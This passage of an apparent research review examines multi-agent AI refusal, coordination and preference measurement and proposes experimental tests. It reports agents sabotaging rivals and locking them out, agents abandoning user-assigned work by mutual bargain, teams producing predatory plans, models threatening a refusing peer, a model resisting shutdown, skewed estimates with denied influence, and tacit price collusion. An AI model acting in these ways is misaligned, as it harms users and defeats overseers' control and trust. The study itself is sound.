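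Hall and Nguyen do not report that any agent stopped working. The design relied on the agents continuing to submit drafts for the manager to reject. Hall and Nguyen suggest that agents with such attitudes may be more likely to shirk or sabotage tasks, but leave that question to later studies. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, that his lab still wanted to connect the attitudes to actual behaviour.

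Hall and Nguyen describe the agents as role-playing, and the many complaints about bad jobs in their training text would give them a role to play. That text also describes strikes, so a model might write as though it were joining one. However, an agent can support a union in a questionnaire by writing a single sentence and still finish its summary.

### Agents that gave up their tasks by agreement

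In one of Anthropic's multi-agent tests, agents abandoned assigned work. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python backend in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

The agents quickly assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. Some episodes ended by force, when one agent locked the others out. Some ended in what Anthropic calls passivity, when all but one of the agents refused to take part. Others ended in a truce, when all three agreed to stand down or settle the conflict in some other way.

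Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, so at most 2% ended in passivity. In some of the runs that ended in a truce, one agent first locked out the others and then let them back in.

An agent that stops fighting over the server has not necessarily rejected the migration, although its passivity can look like refusal. It might complete the work if nobody opposed it. Agents can also become passive without any agreement among them, because each can withdraw separately after its rivals repeatedly undo its work.

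In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict themselves by holding a tournament to see which language performed best. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents conceded the codebase and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

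The losing agents dropped assigned work because of an agreement with their peers, and each would presumably have carried on if alone. This meets part of the definition of coordinated refusal. It differs from a strike, in which all three agents could have done their work but agreed not to. Here, the same backend could not end up in three languages, so at least two of the tasks had to fail. The losers gave up work they could have completed only by defeating the others, and the winner went on with its own task.

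The tournament still shows that agents can make and keep a bargain that overrides their users' instructions. A developer could test whether they would also do this when nothing prevented them from finishing their work. For example, each agent could have its own backend to migrate and access to a shared forum where one agent proposes that they all stop.

### A team that does what one agent refuses

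Working in a group can also make agents less likely to refuse. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles. Both were tested on ten consultancy tasks based on enforcement actions by US federal agencies, and on two software projects in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Across all 12 tasks, the teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics.

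In one task, a regional bank wanted higher profits from consumer lending. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health instead. A team of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing, and minimizing scrutiny from regulators. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

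Many of the agents had less to refuse because the work was divided among them. An agent that searched the web or projected revenue would concentrate on that job without considering the whole plan. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but other agents ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

The comparison with a single agent does not separate these two obstacles to refusal. An experimenter could separate them by showing every member the full plan before it starts work. If the members then objected, the team's behaviour would have come mainly from the division of labour. If they objected privately but still did the work, the cause would look more like the compliance in the off-the-record study.

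The result also depends on the model. Sonnet 4 behaved much like Opus 4.1, but the gap in ethics scores between teams and single agents was much smaller for Opus 4.5. Models from other developers also showed a smaller gap, although they scored lower to begin with.

### Why copies can refuse together without agreeing

If each of five agents independently refuses an order 30% of the time, all five refuse in about 0.24% of runs (0.3⁵). A unanimous refusal would then be strong evidence that something had connected their decisions. But copies of one model that read the same text can't be assumed to decide independently. If the context alone determines whether they refuse, all five refuse in 30% of runs and none refuse in the rest.

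There are many possibilities in between. Each row of this table has the same average refusal rate, and none involves any communication:

| How each agent comes to refuse 30% of the time | All five refuse |
|---|---|
| It has a 30% chance of refusing in every context | 0.24% |
| It has a 60% chance in half the contexts and no chance in the others | 3.9% |
| It always refuses in 30% of contexts and never in the others | 30% |

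Unanimous refusals are 16 times as common in the middle row as in the first. A researcher who knew only the average of 30% would see far more of them than expected and might conclude that the agents had conspired.

Anthropic found that copies of the same model can act very similarly even when they have many options. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents started work at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". They probably did not plan this, because separate branches need different names. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

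An agent that receives an order has far fewer options than one inventing a branch name, so it is even easier for copies to make the same choice. The branch names show that one prompt can make the same action likely for every copy, but they don't give a refusal rate. A researcher has to measure that under the exact prompt the group received.

### How to tell whether agents coordinated

In the earlier example, five agents all refuse, in their shared thread, to install the update and delete the test records. A researcher could run the following tests, each of which should give a different result depending on whether the messages in the thread affected the refusals.

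| Test | If the refusals are parallel | If they are coordinated |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent the same order alone | It refuses about as often as before | At least some agents usually do the work |
| Keep the group but cut its channels | The refusals continue | Most of them stop |
| Check each agent's decision before and after each message | It has already decided to refuse | It decides after a peer's message |
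| Look for conditional promises, then make the condition false | There are none, or they make no difference | Agents that promised to join a refusal do the work instead |

The solo runs need the same instructions, memory and role as the group runs, and enough repetitions to estimate the refusal rate reliably. If each agent refuses alone in 95% of runs, five independent agents will all refuse in 77% of runs, so conversation could not add much. A solo rate near zero, followed by frequent unanimous refusals in the group, would be far more informative about the effect of conversation.

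Blocking direct communication may not stop agents from coordinating. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same and tried to maximize their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. An agent could similarly learn of a refusal from a task that stays open on a status page. Notes from earlier agents, such as those in the overwork experiment, are another channel. If five new agents all read a predecessor's note urging them to refuse, the note would still influence them even if they couldn't talk to each other.

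The timing of refusals may not show whether agents influenced one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does so, Anthropic's agents adopted the same strategy and all defected at the same time. They were able to communicate, but copies following the same reasoning could also defect simultaneously without communicating. Agent B might also post its refusal after reading agent A's message even though it had already decided to refuse. A researcher could check for this by using Batra and colleagues' method to find B's current answer before and after it reads A's message.

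A conditional promise is the most specific of these signs, because similarity between the agents does not explain why one agent's decision would depend on another's. In the migration tournament, each agent promised to give way if another language won. In the software-update example, C might write, "I will refuse if two of you do." The researcher could restart C from that point and change only whether the others refuse. If C refuses in every version, its decision did not depend on theirs, despite what it wrote.

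### How a refusal spreads or stops

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of collective behaviour in which each member of a group has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that member joins in. Someone with a threshold of zero acts even if no one else has.

If the five agents A to E have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 other refusals, A refuses at once. A's refusal meets B's threshold, so B refuses too. Those two refusals are enough for C, and D and E follow in turn. All five refuse, although only A would have done so alone.

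Now raise B's threshold from 1 to 2. A still refuses, but B and C are each waiting for a second refusal, which never comes. Four of the five agents do the work. The effect of a small change depends on whose threshold it is:

| Thresholds of A, B, C, D and E | Agents that refuse |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4 | A |
| 0, 1, **3**, 3, 4 | A and B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, **5** | A, B, C and D |
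| **1**, 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |

Two groups with nearly the same members can therefore behave in opposite ways. An operator who sees one refusal among five agents might treat A's refusal as an isolated fault, even though one more refusal would lead the rest to refuse too.

Promises can let the refusal spread in the second row, where B and C each need two others to refuse. If both promise to refuse as long as two others do, then A and C satisfy B's condition, and A and B satisfy C's. B and C can then both refuse, and D and E follow as before. Conditional promises are worth looking for in a transcript partly because they allow refusals that would not happen if each agent waited to see what the others did.

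An agent can count only the refusals it sees. If the program sends A's message to a coordinator that does not pass it on, the other four do not see the refusal and do the work, even with the original thresholds. In Shen and colleagues' teams, agents had a similar effect when they left out colleagues with ethical concerns.

Exact copies with identical contexts would all have the same threshold in this model, so they would either all refuse at once or all do the work. Real copies vary because their answers are partly random. Laurmaa's experiment with the forbidden folder is the closest measured analogue. If each run had a fixed threshold, measured as the number of teammates that changed their minds, the results imply that it was zero in 44% of runs, between one and four in 30%, between five and eight in 24%, and above eight in 2%. Copies of one language model can therefore have the spread of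 thresholds that a chain needs, whereas majority force pulls every copy equally towards the group.

The analogy is limited because following its teammates and opening the folder also helped the agent finish its report. An agent that joins a refusal leaves its task unfinished, so many more teammates might have to refuse before it joins them. Nobody has measured how an agent's likelihood of joining a refusal changes with the number of teammates refusing.

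Larger groups are more likely to contain an agent that refuses first. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of refusing without prompting, at least one refuses in 23% of groups of five and 92% of groups of 50. Whether anyone follows depends partly on how the others treat the first refuser. Compassion in Machine Learning (2026), a research group, tested how models treat a refuser, using an office task that only one agent, Atlas, could do. Atlas always politely declined, and the model under test decided how to respond. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations without being instructed to apply pressure. Two Claude models almost never made such threats.

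The experimenters built Atlas's refusal into the test, so it isn't evidence that agents refuse spontaneously. The scenario also specified that Atlas would be decommissioned if it did not perform, and some of the threats may have repeated that fact. Still, the four models were trying to get the work done. If one agent in a group of such agents refused first, the others would be more likely to demand that it return to work than to offer to join it.

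### Refusing on principle and refusing with the group

A threshold describes when an agent refuses, but not whether it objects to the work. E could have a threshold of four because it has mild doubts about deleting the records, or because it does whatever everyone else does. When all five agents refuse a harmful order, both explanations fit. An experimenter can separate them by varying the order and the peers' behaviour independently:

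| Order | What the peers do | An agent that objects to harm | An agent that follows the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful | Do the work | Refuses | Does the work |
| Harmless | Refuse | Does the work | Refuses |
| Harmless | Do the work | Does the work | Does the work |

The cases where the peers refuse harmless work would be especially useful, since an agent would have no ethical objection to act on. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal to help shut down a peer resembles the second row because the model had no example of refusal to follow. The conduct of the agents that declined to join the Hugging Face attack also resembles that row, although they were refusing to break the rules with their peers, not refusing their assigned exercises.

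A message can also change an agent's ethical judgement. Suppose agent A writes in the thread that the law requires the company to keep the test records, and agent B then refuses to delete them. B would have deleted them if it had been alone, so its refusal depends on A. But B might have refused just as firmly if it had read about the law in its instructions instead. To test this, the experimenter could remove A's message and state the legal requirement in the instructions. If B still refuses, A mattered as a source of information. If B deletes the records, A's refusal or approval had influenced it.

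An agent's stated reason for refusing work is not enough to establish why it refused. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* reports that Gemini 3 Flash resisted its own shutdown but justified this as concern for its partner, which would lose a collaborator. The presence of a peer made such self-preservation stronger. Likewise, an agent that says it is refusing work for the team's sake may have refused anyway.

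*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* also weighs open refusal against covert resistance. An agent that refuses openly and gives its reasons lets the operator respond, for example by assigning the work to someone else. But a model that overrides explicit instructions because of its own ethical judgement is also less corrigible, meaning harder for people to correct. When a group refuses, the operator's options depend on why the agents refused. Separating them and repeating the order should end a refusal that depended on being in a group, but it would not change the minds of agents that each object to the order itself.

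## Whether a private answer shows a preference

If an agent refuses an order even when it works alone, its objection does not depend on its group. Whether that objection is also a preference depends on the definition. Most of the studies below define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, note that on more demanding views a preference may require consciousness or a particular internal structure. Experiments on choices cannot establish that a model has either.

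Even in the weaker sense, one confidential answer is not enough. A preference should also meet four criteria:

| Criterion | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|
| It is stable under repetition and rewording | Many private answers to equivalent questions |
| It is consistent across choices | Choices among three or more options, and in different kinds of task |
| It shows in action at a cost | Choices in which the agent gives up something else it pursues |
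| The prompt does not supply it | The same choices after the experimenter removes or reverses the agent's role, history or stated belief |

A large enough set of private answers can meet the first two criteria, but the third requires behaviour and the fourth requires a comparison between prompts. A chain of thought alone meets none of the criteria, because it is one more text produced from the same prompt. Activations can show that many choices share an internal basis, subject to the limits described earlier.

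### Stability

Repeating a question measures sampling noise, while rewording it also measures how much the answer depends on the wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked eight models to choose between two answers about a set of statements. When the models received an identical question three times, 6.3% of their choices changed at least once. With three equivalent wordings, the figure was 10.5%, so rewording added about four percentage points.

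An agent can answer consistently under one version of a prompt and still change its answers under another. Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a 42-item questionnaire on psychological wellbeing, adapted from one for people and scored from 42 to 294. Claude Opus 4 averaged 178 over 20 runs, with a standard deviation of about five. When the prompt also asked it to put its reply in a code block, the average rose to 204. Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 210 to 253 after it read an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench. Repeated runs of a single version would not have revealed these shifts.

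A question's setting can affect a model's answer more than its wording does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries on six traits. Rewording the prompt significantly changed 8.9% of the countries' ranks, while changing the model's stated deployment context changed 35.6%. Most of the changes were small, since the rankings on subjective traits still correlated at 0.92 across contexts. An agent's confidential answer in a boardroom scenario may therefore be a fair guide to its answer elsewhere, but that would need to be tested.

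The order and labels of the options need the same check. If a choice flips when the labels change from a/b to x/y, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats it as a response to "surface form", not a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the order of survey options for five models, or asked for a number instead of the option's text. The answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

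An agent can choose consistently because of superficial features of the answers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose among short answers when none is clearly best. They examined 29 features of the answers, such as length, alphabetical order and sound, and found strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them. An agent that reliably picks "wait" over "install" might therefore be picking the shorter word.

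### Consistency across choices

If an agent prefers waiting to installing, and installing to cancelling the update, it should prefer waiting to cancelling. If it chooses cancelling over waiting, its choices form a cycle that no ranking can describe. An agent that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models for cycles using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and repeated the question with the order swapped. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sets of three contained a cycle. The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome, which varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

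P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. The formula fits larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in them.

Coherent answers are not enough to show that a model has preferences. An agent that always picked the shorter description would have no cycles in its choices, except among descriptions of equal length. The questions also forced a choice. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale and found a similar hierarchy, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" every time. They conclude that the forced choice produced the hierarchy.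 The neutral answer may also be an artefact, because developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives count equally. Neither format shows what the model would do if it had to allocate medicine.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings together predict a model's choices better than a single ranking does. An agent's public and private answers could then follow different rankings, with neither being the real one.

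A preference should also be consistent across different kinds of task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) first asked models directly about their priorities, then had them play three social dilemmas, games in which one player's interests conflict with those of others. Without an assigned persona, the models' answers suggested more concern for other players and the environment than their moves, which favoured their own payoff. An agent's confidential statement about what it would like the group to do is more like an answer to a direct question than a move in a game.

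### Action at a cost

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out whichever option they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a short or a double-length version of the same job. Models picked the short version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The gap was larger in more capable models. A general preference for short answers can't explain the gap, because the comparison held output length fixed.

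Having to do the work makes the choice more than a remark, but it is a cost only if producing text costs the model something, and nobody has shown that. Tagliabue and Dung tried to add a price. Their agents could walk between four rooms of letters and answer the ones they read. One room held letters on subjects the model had earlier said it would like to discuss, two held coding problems and repetitive tasks, and one held criticism of the model. In some sessions, entering the preferred room cost ten times as much as entering the critical one. In others, the critical room paid ten times as much. The table gives the average number of letters read per session:

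| Condition | Opus 4, preferred | Opus 4, critical | Sonnet 4, preferred | Sonnet 4, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coins | 4.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Preferred room costs most | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Critical room pays most | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 read most in its preferred room throughout, although that room's lead nearly vanished when the critical room paid more. Sonnet 4 switched rooms for the reward. Sonnet 3.7 had no clear initial favourite and followed the reward. Tagliabue and Dung take the persistence of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 despite the charges as a sign of strong preference, since a tenfold price should drive most buyers away. But the coins bought nothing else, each agent received 200 of them free when the charges began, and one entry fee gave access to every letter in the room, so an agent could ignore the price and lose very little.

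The game in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) shows the same weakness more starkly. A model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points, but picking 3 also brings a period of shutdown or human oversight, rated from 0 to 10. A model that gave up the third point only at high ratings would be making an orderly trade-off, but both the points and the shutdown exist only as sentences in the prompt.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first fitted utilities for seven models, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and these predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fit. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund an outcome if the model won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Judges compared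 the text written for a high-ranked outcome with the one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome, or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

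The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly made no detectable difference. They wrote worse for harmful causes, so they had not ignored the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers probably train models to oppose, so the worse writing is hard to separate from the effect of a refusal policy.

Values can influence behaviour when the agent controls the outcome more directly. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them the result would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first arrived at 54 million, then revised its figure step by step to 36 million while insisting that it was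 being honest. The model gave up some of the accuracy the user had asked for, and its written reasoning denied the influence. This meets the third criterion better than worthless coins do. An agent's denial of any preference, even in private, is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### What the prompt supplies

In several of the experiments on public and private answers, the prompt stated the belief that the agent later gave as its private answer. Deleting that statement is the obvious way to check whether the answer depends on it, but the role assigned to the agent can still imply a preference.

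Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to complete from pairs drawn from a pool of 6,000. Using the models' activations, they derived a single direction that predicted how much a model would favour a task it had not yet compared. The direction also influenced Gemma's choices. Adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other moved the chance of choosing the first from about 1% to 99%.

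Gilg and colleagues then gave Gemma an evil persona. Harmful tasks, which had scored below harmless ones along the same direction, now scored above them. The personas shared some of the mechanism for ranking tasks, but their rankings differed, and the researchers found no clear sign of underlying preferences common to all of them. On this evidence, the model may have no preferences apart from those of a persona. It is still possible to test what the model chooses as its default assistant, and whether a choice persists under personas unrelated to it.

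The fourth criterion is whether the agent brings the preference to the situation or picks it up there. A preference the agent brings could come from training, but that can't disqualify it, since people's preferences also come from somewhere. Wang and colleagues argue that some of the preferences they found, including the aversion to tedium, were not deliberately trained, because developers want models that do dull work. They could not test where these preferences began because they had no access to the models before the later stages of training.

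### Other readings of dissent and refusal

An agent that objects in confidence, or stops work, may be doing so for reasons other than a preference. Each reading predicts something that the others do not:

| Reading | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A preference | The choice reverses when the options change places |
| A role from human writing about work and protest | The agent still objects when the same task comes without a boss, colleagues or a grievance |
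| A trained refusal policy | It refuses harmless work under some terms and accepts identical work under others |
| Agreeableness towards whoever asks | It gives the same answer to someone who plainly hopes for the opposite one |
| Behaviour fitted to a suspected test | It behaves the same way in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test |

The role reading, which Hall and Nguyen themselves apply to the overwork experiment, is the hardest to refute because human writing contains a role for almost any behaviour. Tagliabue and Dung observe that role-play accounts tend to predict incoherence across situations but can also accommodate coherence. The reading is testable only if a researcher names the role beforehand. If the role is "exploited worker", an agent that objects just as often to light, well-paid work is not playing it. Gilg and colleagues' results also suggest that playing a role is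 compatible with having a preference, since a persona can have a preference that guides choices while the persona lasts.

Refusals can depend on trivial features of a prompt. Sonnet 3.7 answered the wellbeing questionnaire in every format except one, which asked for a flower emoji after each word. In that format it declined so many of the same items, usually on the grounds that an AI should not answer them, that Tagliabue and Dung had to drop the results. Such a refusal is weak evidence that the model objects to the task itself, and several copies of one model could all refuse this way at once.

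Agreeableness is a particular problem for confidential questions, because someone who promises secrecy seems to hope for a secret. Wang and colleagues found that models choosing which question to answer showed a related tendency to avoid those whose honest answer the asker would not like. The models would pick an otherwise equal question instead about 86% of the time. A design in *Social Priors* (2026) could help separate agreeableness from preference. It offers a model pairs of tasks in both orders, lets it decline both, and varies whether the work is described as benefiting a user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. An agent that was only trying to please should lose its preference when nobody will read the result.

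Betley and colleagues attribute the skewed estimates in the donation bet to the model's own values, but the model may have been serving what it took to be the user's wishes. In one transcript, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reasoned that the user wanted the good cause to win. This objection applies less to their investment question. Claude models rated a collapse of the AI boom less likely when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI, and a user has no evident reason to want that difference.

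In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot runs, Opus 4 often remarked that the rooms might be a test of its reasoning or ethics. It stopped saying so after they changed the tone of the critical letters, but it may still have suspected a test. Wang and colleagues argue that test awareness threatens their results less than most, since a model can't easily guess whether sorting ten words or sorting twenty is the "right" choice. But any model familiar with writing about AI safety could guess what experimenters are looking for in a strike vote.

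### Whether dissent is worth reading anyway

A private objection can be useful to an operator even if it is unclear whether it shows a preference. If an agent privately reports that an update failed on one type of server, the operator can check the server. The objection may also predict behaviour. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier study by Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Hall and Nguyen also take seriously changes in what agents say about their work, without claiming that the agents are conscious.

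However, attributing an attitude to an agent is a way of explaining its behavior, and a wrong explanation leads to the wrong fix. A company that mistook its agents' complaints for resentment might shorten their hours when it should have deleted a sentence from the prompt. The company could also be manipulated, because anyone able to write into an agent's context could make the agent profess a grievance. The competition results also suggest that even a coherent set of stated preferences may be no help in predicting how well the agents will work.

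These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The first concerns what an objection says and how well it predicts later conduct, which an operator can check, while the second concerns a motive, which takes far more evidence to establish. Denials deserve the same caution. Tagliabue and Dung point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, the denial is not evidence either way.

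### One agent that votes to stop work

Suppose five agents, A to E, are moving a company's customer records to a new database. After their work is rejected several times without explanation, A proposes that they stop until the manager replies. All five vote to stop. When the operator asks C in confidence, C answers, "I would rather finish the migration."

The operator restarts C from that moment 100 times, using five wordings of the question and putting the options in both orders. C answers "finish" 90 times, and the wording and order make little difference. When offered a third option, to move only the urgent records, C ranks it between finishing and stopping, and its rankings contain no cycles. The answer now meets the first criterion and part of the second, though C has only answered questions so far.

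Next, the operator gives C a way to continue that the others cannot see, and C completes the migration in 85 of 100 runs. The operator then makes the migration use computing time that C needs for another assigned job. C now completes the migration in 60 runs when it would take a tenth of that time and in 20 when it would take all of it. This steady decline is what one would expect from a preference of limited strength. If C had completed the migration equally often regardless of the time it took, a fixed habit of completing tasks would be the better explanation.

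C's instructions also include the sentence "You take pride in finishing what you start." Without it, C might answer "finish" in only 50 of 100 runs. The preference would then have come from that sentence, however stable C's choices had been and whatever C had given up to make them. If C still answered "finish" in about 90 runs, the sentence would not explain the answer, but C might still be telling the operator what it wants to hear, since an operator presumably wants the work done. So someone who supports the stoppage should also ask C the confidential question. If C told that person it would rather stop, its first answer would have depended mainly on who was asking.

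C's vote needs the same tests as its private answer. Suppose C continues in 85 runs when the other agents cannot see its answer and in 25 when they can. C may prefer both to finish the work and not to break with its colleagues, so that both answers reflect a preference. Or it may be playing the role of a loyal worker with private doubts. To distinguish these, the operator could repeat the choice with the same five agents and the same visibility, but no mention of a dispute, a manager or a vote. If C still continued less often when the others could see its answer, the story of a strike could not be the reason.
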